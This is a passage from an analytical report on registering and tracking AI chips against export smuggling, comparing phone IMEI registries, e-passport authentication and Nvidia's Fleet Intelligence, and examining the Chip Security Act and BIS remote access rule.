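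BIS could have looked up that serial number in a registry and ordered the last recorded owner to account for the rack. If the owner could produce it and all 72 GPUs answered from their registered site, the loan documents would be wrong; the borrower in Shanghai might have given the number of a rack it didn't have. If the owner couldn't produce the rack, BIS would know which sale to investigate.

Such checks would not show who was using Megaspeed's chips. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained in his opening statement about both smuggling and Chinese developers' remote use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

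### An order that Nvidia turned down

Sometimes a seller can stop a smuggling scheme before any chip needs checking. Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to send to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the buyers had failed its vetting and "did not receive GPUs from us". Nvidia's statement covers only its own sales, and other sellers may be less careful.

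| Case and status | Method of diversion | Check that would have failed | What the system would still have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang is a fugitive | Alleged front buyer, unmarked boxes and replicas | First check, by mid-July 2025 for the $510 million batch; signed challenge during an inspection | Servers shipped before the first deadline; the recipients in China |
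| H100s and H200s: Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, Gong and Yuan face charges | Purchases inside the United States, false papers and alleged relabelling | First check, from December 2024 | GPUs exported within days of purchase; A100s without a reliable signed identity |
| Megaspeed: under investigation, denies wrongdoing | Alleged diversion from Southeast Asia | Possibly the first check, in late 2024, and a random inspection | Any remote use by Chinese customers |
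| Zheng, Kelly and English: charged | Alleged attempt to buy through Thailand | None, because Nvidia says its vetting stopped the sale | Purchases under other names from less careful sellers |

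## What have registries of phones and electronic passports shown?

No national registry of AI chips has run long enough for anyone to measure its results. Governments have far more experience with mobile phone registries and electronic passports and identity cards. Phone registries rely on a number that people can rewrite, while electronic passports and identity cards use cryptographic keys, as a chip registry would.

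### The number in every phone

Every mobile phone has an IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), a 15-digit number such as 911347850560031. The first eight digits identify the brand and model, the next six identify the individual phone, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. ITU's *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020), a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, explains that when someone switches a phone on, the SIM card has to authenticate itself to the network, but the phone only reports its IMEI. The network can look that number up and refuse service if it is on a blocklist.

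A thief can get around one network's blocklist by putting another network's SIM in the stolen phone. ITU (2026) therefore describes a central register that sends the same lists to every network in a country. Some countries also keep a list of permitted phones and block any phone that isn't on it.

### Recovered phones and import taxes

India launched its Sanchar Saathi platform in 2023. Owners use it to report lost or stolen phones, and if someone later puts a SIM in one, the police receive the details. According to Press Information Bureau's *Sanchar Saathi App* (2025), a government fact sheet, by December 2025 India had blocked more than 4.2 million lost or stolen phones, traced about 2.6 million, and returned 730,000 to their owners, just over a quarter of those traced.

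Handset recoveries rose from 65,581 in the first year to about 230,000 in 2024 and 470,000 in 2025, according to *Sanchar Saathi drives sharp rise in handset recoveries*. Police recovered more than 77,000 in July 2026 (IANS, *Sanchar Saathi helps recover over 77,000 stolen handsets in July*, 2026). These figures show that a register can help police find phones, but they don't measure whether it has reduced theft.

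Pakistan's register, DIRBS, also helps the government collect import taxes. According to a study by the Pakistani telecom regulator, reported by Business Recorder, the tax authority expected 56 billion rupees from commercial phone imports in 2019–20, up from 22 billion a year earlier. Taxes paid by individuals, which had raised nothing before, brought in another 4.14 billion in about 13 months. The regulator was assessing its own system and the 56 billion figure was a forecast, but DIRBS plausibly increased revenue, because importers have a strong reason to declare phones that won't work otherwise.

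Lost or stolen phones make up less than 1 percent of those Pakistan has blocked. Profit's *PTA blocks 100 million mobile devices in fiscal year 2024-25* (2026) gives about 868,000 lost or stolen phones, nearly 72 million counterfeits and 27 million with duplicate or cloned IMEIs. These are probably running totals, though Profit presents them as one year's figures, since CWPakistan's *In 2022 PTA used DIRBS to stop 175000 stolen mobile devices* had already reported 29.56 million duplicate IMEIs.

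### Six phone numbers on one IMEI

Technicians can rewrite the IMEI of some phones with "flashers", tools originally made for repairs. Industry standards have required IMEIs to resist tampering in all phones approved since June 2002, but ITU concedes that this hasn't solved the problem. Makers of counterfeit phones have no reason to follow these standards.

ITU collected several estimates of how common duplicate IMEIs are, all from 2020 or earlier. Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, put them at 10 to 25 percent of the devices on a typical network, and sometimes more. The Russian operator Rostelecom found that about 10 percent of devices had a duplicate IMEI or one made up of zeros. In Colombia, almost 13 percent of IMEIs appeared with three or more phone numbers within 30 days. That figure may be too high, since one person can use several SIMs in the same phone.

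If a network blocks every phone that shares an IMEI, it may also block the original. CWPakistan reported 880,000 cloned IMEIs in use with 5.28 million phone numbers, an average of six numbers per IMEI. Blocking all the phones with these IMEIs could cut off hundreds of thousands of people who had bought genuine phones.

One way to find duplicate IMEIs is to compare the times and places of calls, a method listed in ITU's *Addressing mobile devices with a duplicate unique identifier* (2020). If the same IMEI appears in calls from Karachi and Lahore ten minutes apart, two phones must be using it. Pakistani manufacturers still complain that counterfeiters copy IMEIs from genuine, legally imported phones, according to PhoneWorld's *How IMEI Cloning Fuels Pakistan’s Fake Phone Market*.

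ITU's 2020 report suggested making phones prove their identity by signing a nonce with a key tied to the IMEI at manufacture. Nobody had yet put this into practice for phones, but H100s prove their identity in much the same way. A chip registry could therefore avoid the phone registers' main weakness for H100s, but not for chips it could identify only by serial number.

### Colombia's unregistered phones

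Colombia began registering phones in 2011 to reduce theft. It has a blocklist and a list of permitted phones. In *Ensayo y error*, an analysis for the digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, Castañeda (2020) examined how many phones the networks added to the blocklist and why.

| Year | Reported stolen | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.22 million | 0.45 million |
| 2014 | 1.41 million | 2.19 million |
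| 2015 | 1.11 million | 2.31 million |
| 2016 | 1.33 million | 3.37 million |
| 2017 | 1.48 million | 2.39 million |
| 2018 | 1.24 million | 1.65 million |

Thefts stayed at around 100,000 a month, with no lasting rise or fall. From 2014, the networks blocked more phones for being unregistered than for being stolen. Castañeda attributes most of these blocks to owners who hadn't completed the paperwork.

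The figures don't prove that the register failed, because thefts might have increased without it. Police records go back to 2003, but they covered less than 10 percent of the thefts in the blocklist data, so Castañeda couldn't use them to estimate thefts before 2011. The government also set no clear targets for the register. BIS could establish a baseline by inspecting a random sample of exported chips before a registry opens, then repeat the inspection each year. If the share of missing chips didn't fall, BIS would have reason to change the registry or close it.

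Colombia also blocked phones that lacked the regulator's technical approval, a rule that had little to do with theft. It abolished the rule from October 2025. That December, the regulator wrote to the operator Claro because customers complained that the company was still refusing to register such phones (CRC (2025)). If BIS changed the rules of a chip registry, it would have to make sure that exporters and data centres stopped applying the old ones.

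Registering AI chips should be less of a burden than registering phones. Colombia needed paperwork from millions of people, most of whom had no reason to know about IMEIs. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and a data centre operator can register thousands of GPUs with one file. Smaller owners would probably make most of the honest mistakes.

### Chips that need no phone network

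A phone needs a mobile network to make ordinary calls, and only a few licensed companies run those networks in each country. The regulator can have a phone blocked nationwide. A GPU in Shenzhen can train a model without connecting to a network outside the building. It needs no SIM, so the method Indian police use to trace phones wouldn't find it, and BIS couldn't tell a Chinese network to refuse it service.

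Phone registers have a similar gap at national borders. A stolen phone may still work in a country that doesn't use the same blocklist. A Pakistani official told GSMA (2023), the mobile industry's trade association, that Pakistan exempts visitors' roaming phones from its register. This gap would matter much more for a chip registry because smuggled GPUs are by definition in the wrong country.

The high price of GPUs both hinders and helps tracing. Someone who sells a stolen phone can't spend much on disguising it, but a smuggler with $30,000 GPUs can afford a laboratory to disguise them. Inspectors can also afford to spend more on each GPU, and they can find thousands in one building, whereas no police force could inspect India's phones this way.

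### Signed data and signed challenges

An electronic passport has a chip that stores the holder's details and photograph, signed by the issuing state. A border officer's reader can check this signature, a step known as passive authentication. This check confirms that the state issued the data and that nobody has changed them, as Passenger Terminal Today explains.

This check can't detect data copied onto another chip, as the toy RSA keys from earlier show. Suppose the state's public key is (33, 3), its private key is 7, and the passport's data hash to 4. The state computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and stores the remainder, 16, as the signature. The reader computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a forger changes the photograph and the hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. But if a forger copies the original data and the signature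 onto another chip, the copy passes because both are genuine.

Active authentication exposes the copy by making the passport's chip sign a random challenge with a private key. The state signed the matching public key along with the chip's other data, so a forger can't replace it. The copied chip has the public key but not the private one, so it can't sign the challenge correctly. International standards require states to sign the data but make active authentication optional. Some passports use a different test that also makes the chip prove it has a private key.

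An officer can also compare the traveller with the passport's signed photograph, so a copied passport is useful mainly to someone who looks like its owner. No equivalent check is ready for use with GPUs, so a chip registry has to require the challenge. If it accepted a stored certificate as proof of identity, a smuggler could present the same file for any number of GPUs.

### How borders get the issuers' keys

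A passport reader needs the issuing state's certificates to check a passport. States can exchange these directly or through the Public Key Directory, a database run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. ICAO launched a new version of the directory in March 2026 (ICAO, 2026). According to International Airport Review's *ICAO improve global border management security*, ICAO also publishes a Master List of certificates that member states have delivered to it in person, because some border authorities had struggled to obtain them.

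ICAO's Public Key Directory had 111 members in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport*, while ICAO has 193 member states. Membership is a poor measure of how many borders run the checks, because a state can join without checking every passport and a non-member can get certificates elsewhere. Reliable figures for how often border officers use passive or active authentication are hard to find. In the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, ICAO stresses that the passports' benefits depend on whether receiving states carry out the full check.

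Missing certificates can also cause trouble for honest travellers. Biometric Update described Nigeria's full integration with the directory as a step towards solving the authentication problems of some of its passport holders. A genuine AMD accelerator could similarly fail authentication if a registry had Nvidia's root certificate but not AMD's. This should be easier to fix for AI chips, because only a few makers, rather than nearly 200 states, would have to supply certificates. Getting data centres to run the check regularly will probably be harder.

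### Estonia's 760,000 suspended certificates

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and log in to government services. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in how the cards' chips, made by Infineon, generated RSA keys. RSA depends on multiplying two secret prime numbers, and the chips chose primes that followed a pattern.

Suppose a public key contains 9,211, the product of 61 and 151. Someone who tries the primes in order, starting with 2, finds 61 on the 18th attempt. But if the chip uses only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 30, the first two candidates are 31 and 61, so the second attempt succeeds. The real attack used more advanced mathematics but also relied on a pattern in the primes. An attacker needed only the public key, not access to the card.

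The repair took months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | Researchers warn Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) |
| 25 October | New cards no longer have the flaw |
| 3 November | Estonia suspends the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| 8 December | About 330,000 cards updated |
| 22 December | 352,000 updated, including about 268,000 from home |
| April 2018 | Estonia begins to revoke the certificates of cards not yet updated |

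The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). RIA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited it (RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018)). Holders lost electronic services, but their cards remained valid as physical identity documents.

Estonia suspended the certificates before most people could update their cards. Seven weeks later, 54 percent of the suspended cards still hadn't been updated. Of these, about 220,000 had been used electronically at least once that year, according to RIA's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017). Data centres could probably update GPUs faster, since one operator can install new firmware on thousands at once.

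However, Estonia's repair might not be available for AI chips. A software update gave the existing cards new keys, so the state didn't have to replace them all, but new firmware can't change the identity key in an H100's fuses.

Estonia and its supplier also disagreed about when the first warning came. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, said he had told Estonia about the flaw in June 2017. Estonian agencies called his information very vague and said they had learned of the flaw from the researchers in late August, according to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. An agreement between BIS and Nvidia could avoid such a dispute by requiring written notice of any suspected key flaw within a few days, with a list of the affected chips.

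A separate fault came to light within a year. The manufacturer had generated the keys of more than 70,000 Estonian cards outside the chip and copied them in, so someone could have kept a copy. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that the manufacturer did this to avoid long queues. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. About 12,500 of the cards were still in use, and their holders had two weeks to replace them. A card whose key was made outside the chip signs challenges like any other, so a registry couldn't detect this shortcut by testing finished GPUs. BIS would need auditors at the factory to watch how Nvidia creates the keys.

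## What tracking is already in use, and what would US law require?

The United States has no registry of AI chips, but by December 2026 parts of a passport system were in place or nearly so. Nvidia had a monitoring service that listed customers' GPUs and checked some of the GPUs' identity keys. Congress was preparing to vote on a bill that would require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. BIS had begun to regulate who could use exported chips over a network.

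### The software on each server

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service helps data centre operators find GPUs that are overheating, idle or about to fail. The service also keeps an inventory of the GPUs, so Nvidia now presents it as a tool against smuggling. It is free to anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

An operator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on every server. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an administrator then enrols the server with a token, a secret code that links it to the operator's account. The server appears on the operator's dashboard one to five minutes later. From then on, the agent sends telemetry, a stream of automatic readings, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's notes on the agent's code (2026) list readings such as the GPUs' power use, temperature, clock speed and errors,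 along with the server's network use and drivers. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can check what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence also attests the GPUs through Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, once a day or whenever the operator asks. According to Nvidia's introduction to Fleet Intelligence, this attestation works only on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but doesn't attest them.

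This is a serious omission for export control. The H100s and H200s in the Super Micro and Hsu cases were Hopper GPUs, and Nvidia's attestation service can check their keys when other software calls it. Without that check, the inventory would identify an H200 in Johor only by the numbers its driver reported, which its owner could falsify.

Nvidia mentions signatures only for the attestation, not for the rest of the telemetry, so an owner could alter the agent and send invented temperatures for a server that was no longer there. A Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen that sent its traffic through a computer in Johor could send real telemetry and still pass the daily attestation, because that check covers its key and firmware but not its location.

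### Where the location comes from

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the location and identity of their GPUs, but it has detailed only the identity check. Tom's Hardware relayed a December 2025 Reuters report that the software times messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. At the time, Nvidia hadn't formally confirmed that the software could locate a GPU. Nvidia's introduction to the released version doesn't mention message delay, and its list of what the agent monitors doesn't include location.

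The user guide describes a simpler method, where the operator enters the location. A newly enrolled server is "Unassigned" until the operator puts it in a "compute zone", a group of machines in the same data centre, state or country. The guide doesn't mention any check that the operator has chosen the right zone. If someone assigned a server in Shenzhen to a zone called Johor, the inventory would list it under Johor.

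Timing could expose the false entry, but only if Nvidia timed a signed answer from the GPU and compared the result with the entry. The answer must be signed because a computer left behind in Johor couldn't forge the GPU's signature.

An operator can download the inventory as a spreadsheet and give it to BIS. Nvidia's instructions for signed reports describe a version with a digital signature, which anyone can check with Nvidia's public key. An auditor could use the signature to confirm that the operator hadn't deleted a line or changed a serial number after downloading the file. The signature wouldn't reveal a false compute zone that was already in the report.

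It also can't reveal servers that the operator never enrolled. Suppose an operator buys 1,000 eight-GPU servers, enrols 900 and sends the other 100 to China. Its signed report lists 7,200 GPUs, all of which may be genuine and in the right place. To notice the missing 800, the auditor has to know that the operator bought 8,000. Nvidia may not know this if the servers came from another company, so the auditor needs the sales records that a registry would hold.

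Old records may also be missing. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, and the operator can change the period. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 26 months after an official saw its unopened boxes. Under the default setting, the inventory data from the month of that visit would have been deleted more than a year before BIS acted.

Accounts differ on how much location data Nvidia sees. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that Nvidia could see whether its chips appeared in forbidden regions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. But the data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so Nvidia may be limited only by what it has agreed to look at. If Tom's Hardware is right,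 BIS would normally have to get the location from the operator it was auditing.

### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia's December 2025 blog post announcing the software called it an "optional service". Nvidia tested it with early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, and made it generally available in May 2026. Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

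Nvidia has since given some cloud companies a reason to accept chip tracking. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 6 November that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol in tracking. Partners get a public endorsement from Nvidia and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia hadn't said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

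On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud is a cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs.

| Stage | Who has to use it | Known cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to October 2026 | nobody | none |
| Early November 2026 | cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking partner status | no partner status or preferred access to chips |
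| Announced 30 November 2026 | all neoclouds outside the United States | none announced |

The new requirement would apply to companies such as Megaspeed. It wouldn't apply to Hao Global, which bought its GPUs in Texas, or to a university, manufacturer or reseller that doesn't rent out the GPUs it buys. A front company could avoid the requirement by claiming to be one of these, unless Nvidia or the server's seller checked what business it was in.

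Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a little over a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2025. Even if each GPU were as fast as 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2026. Until November, most operators joined by choice, and an operator that planned to sell its GPUs to China would have been among the least likely to volunteer.

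### If a customer removes the software

Nvidia didn't say in its announcement what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to install Fleet Intelligence or removes it after obtaining GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* pointed out that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. Nvidia also gave no start date and didn't explain how it would check locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

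The agent only reads data, and Nvidia says it contains no kill switch. Even if the agent located a smuggled GPU in China, Nvidia couldn't turn the GPU off, as Tom's Hardware noted when Nvidia first described the service.

Any penalty would therefore have to be commercial, such as losing partner status or future orders. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also called the new American rules "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed screening (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

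Nvidia would first have to notice that the software had been removed. On its dashboard, a server whose owner has uninstalled the software may look much like one with no power or network connection. Nvidia could allow a few weeks for repairs, then visit the site and accept no new orders until the operator showed it the GPUs. It already makes such visits and says it will continue them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

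Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The original version of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location verification for exported AI chips. It defined those chips by BIS's existing control categories, which also include computers that contain them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), an essay whose writer claims no legal expertise, quotes the bill's main passages. Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether the chip had been illegally diverted to a country of concern.

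The committee defined a mechanism broadly. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site would count. Commerce would choose among the options, which include these three, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026):

| Mechanism | Evidence it would give Commerce | How a smuggler might get around it |
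|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the site | a count of the chips there on one day | display replicas, or move the chips after the visit |
| Attestation by a company | the company's own statement about its chips | sign a false statement |
| Ping from the chip | repeated evidence of where the chip is | block the ping, or copy the chip's key |

The company attestation in the second row is a declaration by people, unlike the signed attestation a GPU produces with its key. If Commerce accepted such declarations alone, the law would add little to the assurances front companies already give when they buy chips.

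Rehman's main criticism is that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can prepare, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with their replicas. Commerce could solve this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, since nothing in the passages Rehman quotes prevents it.

Although the bill demands reliable verification, two other phrases give Commerce leeway. The mechanism has to work only "to the maximum extent practicable", and Commerce must rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A company could argue that the requirement doesn't cover a GPU with a faster location check that was still in development on that day. The bill partly compensates by requiring Commerce to study further safeguards against theft, misuse and diversion.

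The text also seems to leave out chips that are already abroad until someone re-exports or transfers them. An H100 that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 would need no mechanism while it stayed there with the same owner. The requirement would apply if the owner lawfully sold it to another Malaysian company, but a smuggler would not arrange a mechanism before an illegal sale. The same problem arises with chips bought inside the United States, such as Hsu's. A location check that Nvidia built into every GPU would cover them, but one that exporters arranged separately for each shipment would not.

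### Reports of diversion and a possible registry

The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to tell Commerce if they had credible information that a chip might have been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping inspectors away from some of its boxes. If that suspicion counted as credible information, such a duty might have obliged Nvidia to report it at once.

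But the duty to report begins only when a maker has credible information, which gives Nvidia a reason not to look at its customers' location data. If it doesn't look, it will rarely have anything to report. Commerce could prevent this by specifying which checks a maker has to run and which results it has to report. For example, it could require Nvidia to report any site where more than 5 percent of the GPUs had sent no data for 60 days.

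None of this amounts to a registry. The original bill would have allowed, but not required, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. The House China committee's summary of the March version, reproduced by Asianet Newsable, lists location checks, reports of diversion and the study of further safeguards, but no central record. In December the journalist Maggie Eastland described the required mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring would require at least a list of chips, but each company could keep its own.

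The bill leaves the reporting rules to Commerce, which could still use them to build a registry. Commerce would have most of the necessary entries if it required companies to submit inventories every month, identified each GPU by the hash of its public key, and asked both parties to a resale to report it. It could also accept a yearly letter from each data centre and do nothing more with it.

### The bill's course through Congress

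The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in the same month that prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed it as untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reported. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

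In the autumn, lawmakers considered adding the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang. Eastland's sources said the negotiations had made "minimal changes" to the text.

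When Eastland reported this, Congress had yet to release the defence package or vote on it, so the attached measure could still fail. Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a different chip bill from the previous year's defence package. But the Chip Security Act had already survived the negotiations between the two chambers, when the White House usually seeks its last changes. If the president signed the package on 31 December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

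The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. This would make location evidence easier to interpret, because a Blackwell GPU sold after the ban began could not lawfully be in China, whereas an H200 might be.

### Who uses the computing power

The BIS remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, addresses a problem that location checks can't solve. It limits rentals to companies from China and other listed countries. The list has 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. The limit applies to exporters as well as data centres, and an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will exceed it. Under American export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by ignoring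 obvious signs.

Suppose an exporter wants to send 2,000 H200s to a data centre in Germany that has no Chinese customers:

1. The exporter asks how the data centre checks its customers and their owners, resolves any doubts, and keeps a record of the answers.
2. If nothing suggests a restricted use, the exporter can ship without a licence under this rule, but must warn the data centre that a later change of use would need BIS approval.
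3. A year later, a company from Beijing asks to rent 1,000 of the H200s. That is above the limit, so the data centre needs a licence before it agrees.

At the third step, Fleet Intelligence might show that the GPUs had become busier, but not who was using them.

BIS can also impose the licence requirement by telling a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of restricted use. It will review applications case by case. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exemption for recommender systems doesn't cover systems that include generative models, so a Chinese shopping company couldn't use the exemption to train a chatbot. An operator that already serves restricted customers and doesn't get a licence in time may lose access to future exports. The Vanguard USA reported that Commerce also said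 it could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and make additions to the Entity List in response.

Nvidia's announcement mentions "BIS audits" but does not describe them. The remote access rule helps an auditor most by requiring exporters to keep a record of a data centre's customer checks. General export rules already require exporters to keep their records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. BIS could therefore examine an American exporter's file on the German data centre without leaving the United States, then compare the customers named in it with the data centre's bills.

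Visiting the data centre is harder, because BIS usually needs the cooperation of the site's owner and the local government. An inspector who got in could use a signed Fleet Intelligence report to choose which GPUs to check, but would still need the billing records to find the Beijing customer.

BIS's legal authority to regulate the rental itself is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the rule. The AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies, so the defence package could resolve some of the uncertainty. Until then, a data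 centre that BIS penalised might challenge the rule in court.

### Malaysia's permits and disclosures

Governments of countries that chips pass through can collect information that BIS can't easily demand. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies have to notify the trade ministry at least 30 days in advance.

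A permit creates a record when a smuggled chip leaves Malaysia, which a location check can't do because the chip is powered off. Malaysian officials could compare the permits with China's import figures. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded more than six times as much in server imports from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded in exports to China. If that gap persisted while few companies applied for permits, officials would have reason to open more crates. Smugglers who label GPUs as adapters won't apply for a permit, so for them the requirement would mainly add a Malaysian offence to the American one.

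Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing the two figures could show whether a data centre has imported more GPUs than it is running. For example, if a data centre reports importing 10,000 GPUs but uses only 3 megawatts, it has enough power for 2,000 of them, at 1.5 kilowatts per GPU including cooling. The other 8,000 may be in boxes awaiting a power connection, or they may have left the country.

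An operator could hide the gap by under-reporting its GPU imports or by wasting electricity. Running 12 megawatts of heaters all year would use about 105 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $10.5 million, or roughly $1,300 for each missing GPU. A smuggler whose GPUs are worth $30,000 each could afford this, but a visiting inspector would probably notice the heaters.

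## Can buyers and rival governments trust such a registry?

A registry of AI chips depends on lawful buyers to register their chips and keep them answering challenges. Many of these buyers are outside the United States and worry about what else an American company or agency could do with the system. That depends on whether the system only identifies a chip, also locates it, or can disable it. Arguments about the Chip Security Act often do not distinguish between these three powers.

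### Identifying, locating and disabling a chip

| Power | What it needs | Possible abuse | Nvidia's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | a key and a signed answer | following one buyer's purchases | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can do it |
| Locating | timed answers to landmarks | finding a data centre its owner wants to keep secret | customers install software for it |
| Disabling | firmware or hardware that can stop the chip | shutting down a lawful data centre during a dispute | Nvidia says its chips have no such function |

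A GPU that fails a location check keeps working unless someone has also built in a way to disable it. Offline licensing would disable a chip without requiring its location.

Nvidia has objected most strongly to disabling chips. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. But it also said that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That position allowed for Fleet Intelligence, software it announced four months later. Nvidia has since decided to make it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

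In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip, including possible tracking and remote shutdown, TechInformed reports. The question about tracking was reasonable, because the White House's AI Action Plan had called that same month for the government to explore location features on AI chips, according to Transformer. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but a buyer can't easily confirm this, because a chip that works normally in every test could still have a hidden command that shuts it down.

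The Chip Security Act leaves kill switches optional, although its supporters say it forbids them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce couldn't use the bill to demand a kill switch, but a maker could still add one, and Congress could require one later.

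Bill Foster, one of the bill's co-sponsors, originally planned to track chips and also prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported in 2025. The present bill would only locate chips, but Foster intends to introduce a stricter one next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A buyer who sees location checks as a step towards remote shutdown therefore has some grounds for concern. Makers could partly address this by using location software that can't change the GPU's firmware, so that nobody could use it to add a kill switch.

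### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warns that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine trust in American chips worldwide.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which cites the H100 prototypes, says Nvidia itself has called location software "technically feasible to develop". It also calls the industry's position a catch-22, because companies that oppose deployment can always say the technology hasn't been tested at scale. According to the Infobae article, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged signals from the chip to be the cheapest of the bill's options.

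The supporters have the better argument about whether a location check can work. The industry's doubts about requiring one worldwide are more serious, because nobody yet knows how often lawful chips would fail the check. A trial on several thousand GPUs in working data centres could measure this within months. The bill accepts site audits in place of an on-chip mechanism, which would help data centres on isolated networks.

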